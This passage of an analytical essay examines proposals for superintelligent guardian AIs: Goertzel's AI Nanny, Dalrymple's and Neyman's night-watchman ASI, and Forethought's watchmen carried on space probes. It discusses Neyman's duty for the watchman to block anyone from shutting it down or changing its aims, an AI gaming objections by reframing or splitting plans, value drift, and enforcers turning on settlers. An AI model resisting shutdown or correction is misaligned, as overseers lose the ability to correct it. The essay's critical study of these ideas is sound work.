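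- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- avoid actions with results that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

The duty to abolish disease and scarcity goes far beyond protection. The Nanny would have to run hospitals, farms and building sites, or direct the people who do, and decide whom to serve first. Buchanan would have left that work to a productive state with a legislature. The duty also widens the ban on threatening technologies, because the ban covers anything that interferes with any other goal, so an invention that disrupted the Nanny's food supply could count as a threat.

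The nearest thing to a legislature is the rule about majorities, which gives minorities little protection. A country of 50 million people has about 0.6% of the world's population, so the Nanny could ruin it without breaking the rule if most other people didn't object. When David Althaus (2011) posted the list of goals on the forum LessWrong, a user called jimrandomh pointed out that the Nanny could also avoid objections by choosing how to present a plan, which heavily affects whether people object, or by splitting an objectionable plan into parts that look harmless. The same user thought the open-mindedness goal was a security hole, since it is very hard to make an AI that accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones.

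The handover poses another problem, because the AI that takes over after 200 years is the sort of technology the Nanny is supposed to prevent, and somebody has to build prototypes of it first. Carl Shulman suggested in the same discussion that Goertzel probably meant to stop only unauthorised or unsupervised work. That would make the Nanny the licensing authority for AI research. Richard Kennaway doubted that the handover would ever happen, pointing out that Britain introduced its present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed it every year since.

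Goertzel's remarks tend to support Kennaway. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it. He also suggested that if 200 years proved too short, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, also considers a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

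### Whether a safe guard is easier to build

Goertzel's case depends on the Nanny being much easier to build than a fully Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. To ban dangerous technologies without blocking useful ones, the Nanny would need to understand what people care about nearly as well as an unrestricted AI would. Because it would control the world, its mistakes would also do just as much harm.

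Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of this objection in 2011, when someone told him that the Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. He found this wholly implausible. A Friendly AI that repeatedly redesigns itself must keep its goals through changes its makers cannot foresee, and nobody knew how to guarantee that. The Nanny would hardly change itself, so he thought building it would be "merely" an enormous science and engineering project.

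jimrandomh agreed that freezing an AI's intelligence is probably a good safeguard during testing, but pointed out that its values can drift anyway, because the world changes and so do the definitions the AI uses to make sense of it. The meanings of words like "disease" and "human" may well change over two centuries. Goertzel conceded that making an AI into a Nanny might be a more serious problem if its designers had a weak understanding of its inner workings. He expected the first advanced AIs to have explicit, written goals, like those in the OpenCog system he worked on. The leading AIs of 2026 are neural networks that acquire their aims through training, and their designers understand them only partly, which supports Muehlhauser and Salamon on this point.

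A smaller job might still be easier to specify. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* records an August 2022 tweet in which the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) said there ought to be a "night watchman Singleton" once the period of acute risk was over. A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Dalrymple's would guarantee people a baseline and do "no more and no less", according to the tweet as reproduced in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*.

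Dalrymple proposed defining harm, roughly, as something that breaks into a person from outside. According to a passage quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, his AI could therefore prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the body. Goertzel's Nanny would also have had to cure cancer.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection has much less force against a night watchman than against a Nanny if safety in this limited sense can be separated from everything else that people value, as Dalrymple hopes. *Safety First* calls this the "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis", and it is still unproven. One of Dalrymple's ideas for putting it into practice was to have an AI minimise the number of boundary violations among its citizens. Nozick rejected that kind of goal in favour of side constraints, and the herders would also worry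 about the word "citizens".

### A watchman for a treaty between rivals

In 2025, Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment (getting AIs to pursue the aims their makers intend), published a more detailed plan, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. He learned only after writing it that Dalrymple and the engineer Eric Drexler had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under essentially the same name.

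Neyman imagines a world in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and people expect it to arrive within a year or two of AIs that still need human decision-makers. Researchers have more or less worked out how to build AIs they can trust, so the remaining danger comes from other people. Small groups might release engineered diseases, and a country losing the race might start a nuclear war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody could successfully resist it. A treaty could replace the race with one superintelligence whose job is to keep the world at peace.

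He claims that some version of the watchman would be acceptable to every major power, that it would keep humanity safe in the short run, and that it would cause almost no lock-in, which is when a rule, value or ruler becomes practically impossible to change. The watchman is named after Nozick's minimal state, but it would work at the level of countries and leave ordinary murders to the police.

Neyman gives the watchman seven duties. The last column below shows the highest rung of the reservoir's ladder that each one seems to need.

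| Duty | What the watchman would do | Highest power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop invasions and mass-casualty attacks | Warn the attacker, then destroy its weapons without injuring people | Disarm |
| Watch for threats | Observe the world closely enough to keep the peace | Observe |
| Prevent rival superintelligences | Stop training runs, or audit the resulting AIs | Make rules |
| Guard its own integrity | Stop anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims outside an agreed procedure | Disarm |
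| Stop premature claims to space | Turn back probes sent to occupy a claimed region | Make rules |
| Prevent other lock-in | Stop, for example, AI-enforced authoritarian rule from entrenching itself | Make rules |
| Stop underhanded negotiation | Forbid extortion between countries | Make rules |

None of the watchman's seven duties involves punishment. None involves taxation either, because Neyman would let the watchman earn its own money. But four involve making rules, and the first goes beyond a protective mandate by allowing the watchman to disarm people.

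### Stopping wars

Neyman expects the watchman to keep the peace mostly by talking. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell the Russians that the invasion would fail, and it would then be rational for them to stop. If they went ahead, it would destroy their weapons without harming the soldiers.

Some acts are harder to classify than tanks crossing a border. One reader of the post asked what the watchman should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a state began to slaughter a regional minority and the minority tried to secede. The reader argued that nobody can describe international politics in simple rules without loopholes, just as libertarians have never settled whether trespassing or squatting counts as starting violence. Neyman's list of catastrophes to prevent includes genocide, which covers part of the second case. But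 to prevent genocide, the watchman would sometimes have to decide when killing had become genocide and use force inside a country against its government.

He also expects trouble over Taiwan. Ideally the watchman would prevent a Chinese invasion, but he thinks the treaty might need an explicit exception to get China to agree, which he would find sad. His model is the United States Constitution. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and how to divide seats in Congress, but they compromised because they wanted a union so much.

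That precedent is less comforting than Neyman makes it sound. The compromise over the slave trade stopped Congress from banning it before 1808, which harmed enslaved people who had no say, and the union fell into civil war about seventy years after its founding. An exception for Taiwan would likewise let the principals reach agreement by sacrificing the safety of some 23 million people who had no part in the negotiations. The watchman would be under orders not to intervene if Taiwan were attacked.

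Another reader doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Bargaining theory helps explain why. Suppose a strong country wants its weaker neighbour's gas field. The field is worth 100, the strong country has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and a war would cost each side 20. If they fight, the strong country can expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50, and the weak one 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Both would rather settle, which saves them a combined 40. If they split that saving equally, the strong country gets 50 + 20 = 70 and the weak one 10 + 20 = 30.

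Now the watchman bans war. If talks fail, the neighbour keeps the field, so it has no reason to give anything away, and the strong country is 70 worse off. Most people would probably call this progress, but the treaty needs the strong country's signature. The comment that first raised this problem describes it in terms of each party's fallback, the outcome it can expect without a deal. War is the fallback behind a lot of today's diplomacy, so a ban changes the terms of every later negotiation, including the one about when the watchman should retire.

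The commenter allowed that a compromise might still be possible if the gains were large enough, and they could be. If the strong country values its survival at 10,000 and the watchman lowers the risk of its destruction by one percentage point, the country gains 100, more than the 70 it gives up. But the powers would have to believe in the danger. They would also have to settle some very hard questions before the launch, even though the plan was attractive because it postponed such questions.

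A signed treaty might not last until the peacekeeping AI was ready. A reader who had come up with a similar "Guardian AI" expected the signatories to be tempted to cheat and race for a decisive advantage, so they would all have to monitor one another. He didn't think this would be stable for long, though it might be a step towards something better. The other route he saw was for one country or company to get ahead and launch the AI without asking anyone else. Goertzel had considered the same two routes for his AI Nanny. The second route avoids the negotiations, but the AI would then answer only to whoever launched it, and the billions of other people it policed would have no say.

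### Keeping the watchman in charge

The AI's first duty, to stop wars, requires surveillance, a ban on rivals and the power to defend itself, because it would fail if it could not detect threats, were weaker than an attacker or were easy to switch off.

Neyman wants surveillance to intrude as little as possible. Armies are easy to see, and he guesses that watching for bioterrorism will be "not that hard", though that may be optimistic if the ingredients become common. One reader suggested that an AI inspector, unlike a human one, could search very widely for a single kind of weapon, report only on that, and then have its memory wiped. Another replied that nobody would have reason to believe the searches were only about weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use the precedent for other things. Laboratories could also agree to inspect each other, but that does little about a weapon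 that someone can make cheaply at home.

Neyman considers rival superintelligences the biggest threat to the peace. The watchman would either stop training runs that might create them or inspect the results, which might involve extensive oversight of training. In practice, it would license AI development, the world's most important industry. To make this tolerable, it would have a duty to keep improving itself so that it could safely let everyone else's AIs become more capable too.

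Goertzel's Nanny barely improves, so everyone else's AIs must stay under a low capability limit for two centuries. Neyman's watchman is upgraded over time, which lets the limit rise, but its aims must survive every upgrade, a problem the Nanny's design was meant to avoid. Neyman sets this problem aside by assuming that researchers have basically solved alignment. One reader asked what happens if superintelligence cannot be controlled in the long run, which Neyman's plan does not address.

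Self-improvement also costs money. Neyman is fairly agnostic about where the money would come from but thinks the watchman might reasonably take part in the world economy, as long as it does so ethically. This would avoid the need for a tax, but it would also create a trader that can see into every army and laboratory on Earth and that no competitor could overpower.

The watchman would defend itself, and under Neyman's proposal nobody could dismiss it except through a procedure agreed in advance. Several readers thought this looked too much like authoritarian rule. One said such an AI would need limits on access to space, control over AI training, a credible monopoly on violence, and enough surveillance to prevent its own overthrow. This reader preferred to speed up defensive technologies and accept more disorder. Another could not see how an AI could be in charge of the world and "also really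 chill".

Neyman replies that the watchman would have a limited role. It would not decide how to share out the universe, and countries could amend its duties or retire it. Another commenter thought that an AI might at least carry out its orders impartially and not use its surveillance for other purposes, which human world policemen have rarely managed. But the commenter also suspected that human institutions could already provide most of what the plan needs, and that countries mainly fail to make binding commitments because they don't know what they want to commit to. If so, they could not write the agreement that the superintelligence is supposed to enforce.

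### Space, lock-in and extortion

The remaining three duties have little to do with keeping the peace today, and they do the most to make the watchman look like a government.

Neyman asks the reader to imagine that in 1700 England had given the other great powers its parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. He argues that nobody today should honour such a treaty, because those powers could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. So if a country such as Singapore bought a claim to a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes. He leaves undecided how claims should open up over time.

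A critic called this duty completely unnecessary because other countries would ignore an absurd claim. Almost everybody else did ignore the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the world outside Europe between them. But a claim is easy to ignore only while the claimant is weak or absent. If Singapore's machines reached a thousand star systems first and fortified them, latecomers would find them occupied and defended. Neyman's concern is therefore reasonable, but blocking the probes means deciding who may own what, and unlike the gas field, the star systems have no existing owner. If the watchman lets nobody settle until everyone agrees, any country can hold up the rest.

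Neyman says very little about other kinds of lock-in beyond naming authoritarian rule enforced by AI. To prevent that, the watchman would have to judge how governments treat their own citizens and step in when a ruler's power was becoming permanent. An authoritarian state would hardly agree to this, and Neyman's proposal needs China's agreement. Keeping the peace would also not address slower dangers. A reader mentioned propaganda by superintelligent AIs and the gradual loss of human influence as machines take over work. The watchman could try to stop the propaganda, but it would have to tell legitimate persuasion from illegitimate, and a small mistake in that judgment might itself cause lock-in.

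Extortion is the strangest item on the list, because it can happen without an invasion or any threat to life. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. One reader objected that most bargaining uses some leverage, and that few nations would want to give theirs up. A possible test is whether the threatened act would be worth doing even if it had no effect on the other side's decision. Refusing to buy expensive steel would pass this test, but drawing the pictures would not. A threatened tariff would pass only if the government wanted the tariff anyway, so the watchman would have to judge the government's private motives.

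Without these three duties, the plan's only aim would be to prevent large-scale violence, though it would still need very strong means. The duties have the watchman regulate property, politics and diplomacy as well. They also make agreement harder to reach, and one reader called some of them poison pills. Another reader wanted the AI to do more, and suggested that if researchers could align a superintelligence, it might be better to have it make people flourish than only keep them from killing each other. The best argument for Neyman's restraint is probably that countries which disagree about what flourishing means can still agree that they don't want a nuclear war.

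### Interpreting and changing the rules

No treaty covers everything, so Neyman wants a way to settle doubtful cases. He suggests a court of people, AIs, or people with AI assistants. Alternatively, the watchman could work out what a particular panel would decide after discussion, or what bargain between the world powers would be fair in proportion to their power.

Proportional power is an odd standard for a world without war, because much of a great power's strength today is its ability to fight, which the peacekeeping AI would remove. If military strength still counts, countries have a reason to keep building armies they can never use. If it doesn't, somebody has to choose another measure, such as population or wealth, and that choice will decide many later disputes. Small countries count for little on any of these measures. A separate court avoids this difficulty and keeps judging apart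 from enforcement, as Locke would have wanted, but the powers still have to agree on who appoints the judges.

Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman would not name the United States and China in the rule, because those countries may not matter in a hundred years. He compares naming them to having a treaty that once gave the Vatican great power and still applied today. Leaving out the names helps, but the rule must then define a major power in a way that will still make sense after a century of superintelligence.

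Requiring consensus also makes mistakes very hard to correct. If five powers each have an 80% chance of agreeing to a sensible repair, and decide independently, all five agree only about 33% of the time. With ten powers, the figure is about 11%. There is a good reason for the requirement, because an easier rule would let a coalition turn the watchman against the countries outside it. But any major power could also block the repair of a bad rule that suited it, which weakens the claim that the plan locks in almost nothing.

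Neyman sees the watchman as transitional. He had set out to write something like a constitution for a world government, but decided that later generations with much wiser AI advisers could do this better. Countries might form such a government, as the American states did, while the watchman protected them. The watchman would not interfere as long as nobody used coercion.

### Smaller and divided watchmen

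Many of the problems come from giving one AI so many duties, and Neyman suggests several ways to divide or reduce them. One is to use separate, specialised AIs to guard against biological threats, stop the deployment of unsafe AIs and negotiate between countries. Each mandate would be narrower and easier to check. However, an attack could still fall outside every mandate, and the powers would need to decide which system prevails if one had to overrule another.

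If the United States and China could not agree on a single system, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee America and its allies, and the American one everybody else. Neyman admits that this leaves some disputes open, and Taiwan is again the obvious example. The American watchman would try to stop an invasion, and the Chinese one might try to stop the American watchman. Nozick's evenly matched protection firms resolved such conflicts by agreeing on a common court. Without one, the two watchmen could repeat their makers' rivalry with better weapons. A reader suggested giving them entirely separate territories and letting people move freely between them, so that a harsh watchman would lose residents. That would restrain the watchmen somewhat, but it would also bring back Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards problem, because one lax territory could produce an AI that threatens all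 the others.

Neyman also considers dividing one watchman's powers among three systems, like the branches of the American government. One system would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the mandate, and a third would act. How much this helps depends on how different the systems are. If each checker misses one abuse in ten, two fully independent checkers would both miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same abuses, so together they might still miss close to one in ten. The case for separation is stronger if, as one reader argued, training an AI to be a good watchman also gives it other values nobody asked for, so that no single system can be politically neutral.

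The most limited version of a peacekeeping AI would have no weapons. If countries refused to give it the means to shoot down missiles, it could still use diplomacy to prevent wars, which keeps it on the two lowest rungs of the ladder. It might prevent a war that would start from a false alarm, because each side could ask it what the other was doing, but it could not stop a government that knew the facts and still wanted to fight. If the world does not yet trust AIs to be aligned, Neyman's fallback is an ordinary treaty under which the major powers build stronger AIs step by step and verify each other's training.

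## Proposals for AI enforcers in space settlements

Some people propose sending an AI guard with every group of interstellar settlers. A guard on Earth could see an army gathering there and reach it within minutes. But light takes years to travel between stars, so a guard that stayed on Earth would learn of an attack on a distant settlement long after it was over.

### Justice at a distance

The investor Peter Thiel wrote in 2009 that outer space offers a limitless possibility of escape from world politics. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) treats that escape as dangerous and sets out a plan to prevent it. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

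Suppose someone in the Andromeda galaxy conquers a neighbouring star. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the news takes 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a fleet takes at least as long to get there. The conqueror and his descendants can hold the star for about five million years before anyone from Earth can punish them, so the chance of punishment in the deterrence condition is close to zero. Someone also has to pay for the fleet, and Forethought expects settlements in nearby galaxies to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences.

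Even communication delays much shorter than those between stars cause trouble. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, such as the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long.

This would matter less if every settlement could defend itself, which Forethought says may be possible if defending a star turns out to be much easier than attacking one. Even then, a single settlement could do enormous damage without invading anybody, by starting a wasteful race for resources, destroying everything within reach, or causing suffering on a vast scale.

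### The race for resources

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of colonists spreading outwards from one star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", craft that can start new colonies around other stars. He assumed that colonies differ in what they want, that whoever lands first keeps the star, and that nobody can enforce any other claim to it.

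The expected number of new colonies from each old one, before allowing for stars that others have already taken, is

G = N / A,

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. Suppose a colony that waits 100 years can launch 1,000 seeds, of which one in 500 survives. It will have two daughter colonies on average. A more impatient colony leaves after 80 years with 500 seeds and has only one daughter, but has her 20 years sooner. After enough generations the impatient line is far ahead, and it takes the best stars. Competition at the very front continues until G falls to one, so that each colony puts its wealth into a great many seeds and on average only one of them survives.

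Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His model predicts less than total waste, because resources that take a long time to exploit remain after the wave has passed. He conceded that he had not looked closely at slower colonists with different values, who might come later and use those resources. He was mainly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, so he did not estimate how much of the universe a colonization race would waste.

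Racing to another galaxy takes a lot of energy. Accelerating a probe to 90% of the speed of light takes 1.3 times the energy contained in its own mass. Reaching 99% takes 6.1 times that energy, and 99.9% takes 21.4 times, not counting the fuel to slow down. On a trip to Andromeda, going from 99% to 99.9% saves about 23,000 years out of 2.5 million. Hardly anybody who just wanted to live there would use that much more energy to arrive sooner, but a racer would, because a racer who arrived even a day after a rival would lose the galaxy.

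A 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium examined how much this favours the wrong people. In its example, "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy lives, live 10 million light-years from "Locusts", who care only about expanding as fast as possible. The Locusts travel at 99.9% of the speed of light and the Eudaimonians at 99%. Ignoring stops and the expansion of the universe, they meet almost halfway between their homes. On the far side of the Eudaimonians' home, the Locusts overtake them only after 1.1 billion light-years. But if both start from the same star, the Locusts get everywhere first. Settlers from Earth would all start from the same star, so a race among them could have the same result.

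The Eudaimonians could also launch equally fast probes and start building good lives once the probes arrive, which would use only part of what they own. Forethought admits the size of the waste is unclear. Waste is probably the weakest of the three reasons for a watchman, unless fast probes need a large share of a star's energy.

### Destruction and suffering

Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, somebody might be able to trigger "vacuum decay", which would create a bubble that grows at the speed of light and destroys every particle it reaches. Nobody would see it coming, because light from the bubble would arrive no sooner than the bubble itself. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a civilisation with the best possible technology could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

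Forethought imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of settled star systems, or roughly 10¹⁵ settlements in total. If each settlement has a one-in-a-billion chance that someone there ever tries to trigger vacuum decay, someone would try in about a million of them. Threatening punishment would be useless, since a successful attempt would leave nobody to carry it out.

Drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. Critics have replied that interstellar wars are very unlikely to unfold as Torres describes. That reply doesn't address vacuum decay, which could happen without a war. Torres's argument is a reason to stay on Earth, while Forethought would let people leave if an AI enforcer went with them.

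Yudkowsky also feared a cruel settlement with strong defences, which might run huge numbers of conscious minds on its computers and create far more suffering than factory farming does today. Unlike a race or a vacuum bubble, this harm stays inside the settlement, so the other settlements can't justify a ban as self-defence, which was the best argument for a narrow mandate at the reservoir. They would need something like Locke's view that anyone may enforce natural law on behalf of the victims, which supports a much wider mandate.

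### Where the plan came from

The immediate source is a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others, who recommend it but don't expect events to follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

The supplement is largely about who should own the resources of space. It also discusses votes and markets as ways to decide which dangerous acts to ban. It suggests in passing that every colonising probe might carry a "nightwatchman ASI" to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought, which turned this suggestion into a design, notes that the idea is older than the supplement. Avi Parrack had described something similar in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, and people at the former Future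 of Humanity Institute in Oxford had been considering similar ideas.

### The protective core

Under Forethought's plan, every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent watchman. At the new star, the watchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the colonists. To do so, it may have to monitor heavy industry and ensure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it. Every probe that leaves the colony must also carry a copy of the watchman. The watchman also stops anyone from breaking the universal code's few prohibitions, which probably requires it to audit how people use computers and other resources.

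On the scale of powers from the reservoir example, this proposal appears to involve observing and blocking. It is in one way easier to arrange than a similar system on Earth, because the AI arrives before anyone at the new star has an army and no great power has to give anything up. The first settlers can read the code before they board, but their children, like the herders, will have had no say.

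Staying ahead of the colonists is harder than starting ahead of them. If the watchman's machines can initially match 1,000 times the colony's industry, and that industry doubles every year, the colony will catch up in ten years. To prevent this, the watchman must either expand its own machines, using energy and metal the colonists could have used, or limit what the colonists build. Taking those resources is much like a tax, and limiting construction is a rule, so even the narrowest version of the plan eventually uses powers from the top of the ladder.

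The watchman would also block departures that break any agreed rules against racing. Limiting probes to 99% of the speed of light, rather than 99.9%, would save over 70% of the launch energy. But if several settlements send probes to the same star at the permitted speed, somebody still has to decide who gets the star. A speed limit therefore works much better alongside a register of claims, so the watchman has to enforce property rights as well.

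### What the optional powers cost

The first optional power is enforcing contracts between distant settlements. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to devote some resources to "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and in return Andy runs copies of Earl on his computers. From far away, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks the same as one full of hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep devoting resources to hedonium for two million years before he finds out. With an AI enforcer at each end, both could rely on the agreement.

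Enforcing contracts adds little compulsion at first, because nobody has to sign one, but it takes away a good deal of privacy. A watchman can look for unauthorised launches by monitoring factories and launch sites, but to check Andy's side of the bargain it has to look inside his computers and recognise who is living there. It also has to interpret the agreement, perhaps long after both men are gone, and hold their successors to it. A parent could sign away the labour of a settlement's unborn children, so the code would need to limit what a contract may contain.

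Forethought lists taxation only as a "maybe". Taxes could pay for scientific research, defence against aliens, or resources set aside for moral purposes. The watchman would have to measure what each settlement produces, and somebody would have to decide how to spend the money, a decision Buchanan would have left to a legislature. Moving matter between galaxies is so slow and uses so many resources that most of the tax would probably have to stay near the people who paid it, which weakens the case for a galactic tax. A tax would also give the watchman an income as well as all the weapons, so the settlements could not restrain it by withholding money, as the councils at the reservoir could by refusing to buy new batteries.

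### How reliable each watchman must be

Forethought says that the watchmen should enforce the code with 100% reliability. A footnote softens this to an expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, well below one. With 10¹⁵ settlements, the expected number is

10¹⁵ × p,

where p is the chance that a given settlement ever commits a forbidden act that its watchman fails to stop. To keep the expected number below one, p must be below 10⁻¹⁵. If p is exactly 10⁻¹⁵ and the failures are independent, there is still a 63% chance of at least one. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a p of about 10⁻¹⁷.

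If a settlement lasts a billion years, a p of 10⁻¹⁵ allows a failure rate of about 10⁻²⁴ a year. Aviation regulators ask that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, or once in 100,000 years of continuous flying. The watchman would have to be 10¹⁹ times as reliable. This requirement is somewhat less extreme than it seems, because the watchman can fail only if somebody attempts the act. If only one settlement in a million ever produces an attempt, the watchman can miss one attempt in a billion and still meet the target.

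Backups deal very well with random faults. If five computers vote on every decision, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong with a probability of about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁷. Adding more computers lowers this probability further.

Voting does not protect against a design flaw, because all five computers will share it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a flaw in the common design makes every watchman fail. The expected number of failures is then a billion, however good the hardware is. No engineer could show that a design this complex has less than a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of a serious flaw, since the engineer's own argument is much more likely than that to contain an error. Forethought's target therefore looks unachievable for watchmen that share a design. For vacuum decay, the chance of any failure at all is a more sensible measure,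 since the first bubble destroys everything it can reach and a second adds little. By that measure, the risk from a flawed design in this example is one in a million, which most people would be very happy with.

### One design or many

Forethought warns that identical AI enforcers would all have the same bug, and considers building them in very different ways to enforce the same rules. The drawback is that with more designs, at least one is more likely to be flawed. If each independent design had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a settlement failed whenever its design was flawed, then sharing one design would create a 1% chance that every settlement fails, while using ten designs would create about a 10% chance that at least one does.

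| | One design everywhere | Ten designs, each in a tenth of settlements | Three designs in every settlement, deciding by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that some settlement fails | 1% | 9.6% | 0.03% |
| Chance that every settlement fails | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.03% |
| Expected share of settlements that fail | 1% | 1% | 0.03% |

If each design has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten fails is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Using ten designs therefore makes it almost impossible for every settlement to fail, but nearly ten times as likely that some do. A single design is better for preventing vacuum decay, because one failure could destroy every settlement. For suffering, the expected amount is the same either way, so ten designs are better for anyone who is especially afraid of the worst case. Ten are also better if the bug makes the AI enforcer turn on the settlers,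 because nine-tenths of the settlements would probably remain free.

Putting three designs in every settlement and letting them vote does better than both on these numbers, but it requires building three superintelligences that can share power over a colony without one of them taking over. It also depends heavily on the designs being independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had programmers at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. When they ran the versions on a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case much more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Different watchmen would also enforce the same code, so adding designs would not help if that code were wrong.

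### Changing the code

A wrong code could last a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals without error, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human institutions drift because officials die and their successors interpret the rules differently. Digital institutions can compare themselves with stored copies and correct any change. Forethought's plan relies on this stability, so lock-in cannot be dismissed as an unlikely accident.

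Forethought accepts that its plan is a lock-in event, and warns that a code too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress. If the British parliament had written such a code in 1700, it would have told the watchmen to respect property, including slaves. Forethought also warns that people will find ways around the wording of a code that is too narrow. It suggests that slow probes, or probes without self-replicating machinery, could safely leave without a watchman. But if the code exempted all slow craft, somebody could hide a dormant factory in a rock and let it drift to another star over 100,000 years.

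Forethought proposes letting legitimate authorities update the code. Everyone might vote to add a new prohibition, or a scientist might discover a new way to destroy the universe and warn all the watchmen. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. If its settlements held a vote from the centre, the proposal would take 50,000 years to reach the edge, the last votes another 50,000 to come back, and the result another 50,000 to go out. People on the edge would then live under a law their ancestors voted on 100,000 years earlier. Eventually the expansion of the universe will stop messages from the centre reaching the most distant settlements, and their code will stay as it is.

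An AI enforcer would also have to verify where an update came from. Anyone who could forge one would control the most powerful machine in every settlement it reached, so the ability to correct a bad code also creates a new catastrophic risk. Forethought doesn't expect to need many scientific updates, because people would probably learn what the physical dangers are before they leave the solar system. That is a reasonable hope for physics, but moral mistakes like the one about slaves may take longer to discover.

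Making the watchmen temporary would avoid some of this. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. In the probe plan, the watchmen might switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. Most lives might be lived after that, free of surveillance. But the galaxies will take more than 100 billion years to drift that far apart, several times the present age of the universe. Even then, stars in the same galaxy will stay within each other's reach, and a vacuum bubble could still destroy all of them. Forethought concedes that switching off the watchmen would leave nobody to prevent mass suffering.

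### Defining suffering and slavery

*AI 2040* includes rules against slavery and torture. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader called such rules poorly defined and nowhere near sufficient. The supplement acknowledges that finding their exact limits might take serious thought by a superintelligence, and raises the questions of what negative experiences are and whether some might be necessary for a very good life.

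An AI enforcer will have to decide which practices to allow. For example, a monastery may require its members to fast and sleep on stone floors. A historian may simulate a medieval siege in enough detail that the simulated soldiers feel pain. A company may create workers who love their work and have never wanted to leave. People disagree about whether this last practice is slavery, and the enforcer will have to choose one answer and enforce it on everybody.

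A reader suggested protecting people's right to leave, so that they can judge for themselves whether their society is tolerable. This is a good idea for adults who know that other places exist, but it helps simulated soldiers less. In space, the right also depends on the watchman, because nobody can leave without a probe that the watchman has approved.

One critic asked why superintelligences wise enough to define torture shouldn't also solve the rest of moral philosophy before people divide up the universe. A member of the *AI 2040* team agreed that using AIs in this way is basically right, but admitted that making them philosophically competent may be very difficult. Another reader defended the simple rules because the likely alternative was an all-out struggle over whose values would fill the universe. He compared the rules to religious truces in which people agreed to tolerate each other.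 The comparison is fair up to a point, but enforcing these rules would require inspecting computers for victims, which the religious truces did not.

Other readers worried about what people might do to themselves. Believers could ask their AIs to keep them faithful to a doctrine forever, and others might copy them to show their loyalty. The watchman could ban permanent commitments that people make without understanding the alternatives, but it would then have to judge whether somebody's faith is well informed, which is very different from stopping catastrophes. A ban on only the largest and least disputed forms of torture would leave many victims unprotected but would be much easier to keep from expanding.

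### Who owns the stars

Respect for property may settle more than all the other items in the code, though it looks like the most modest. In Buchanan's example, the boys divided their marbles before the referee arrived. In *AI 2040*, everyone receives a claim to about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which they may sell. If there are 10¹⁵ star systems, each person would get 100,000.

Critics fear that people who are rich when superintelligence arrives will buy up the claims, and that the watchmen will then protect their holdings forever. More energy can keep a mind that runs on a computer alive for longer, so somebody with 1,000 galaxies could live perhaps 1,000 times as long as somebody with one. One critic compared the scheme to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners took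 control. A reader of *AI 2040* doubted that all the money on Earth could persuade more than a small minority to sell. But even a small minority could be enough to concentrate ownership, since if one person in 1,000 sells to the same buyer, that buyer gets the shares of ten million people.

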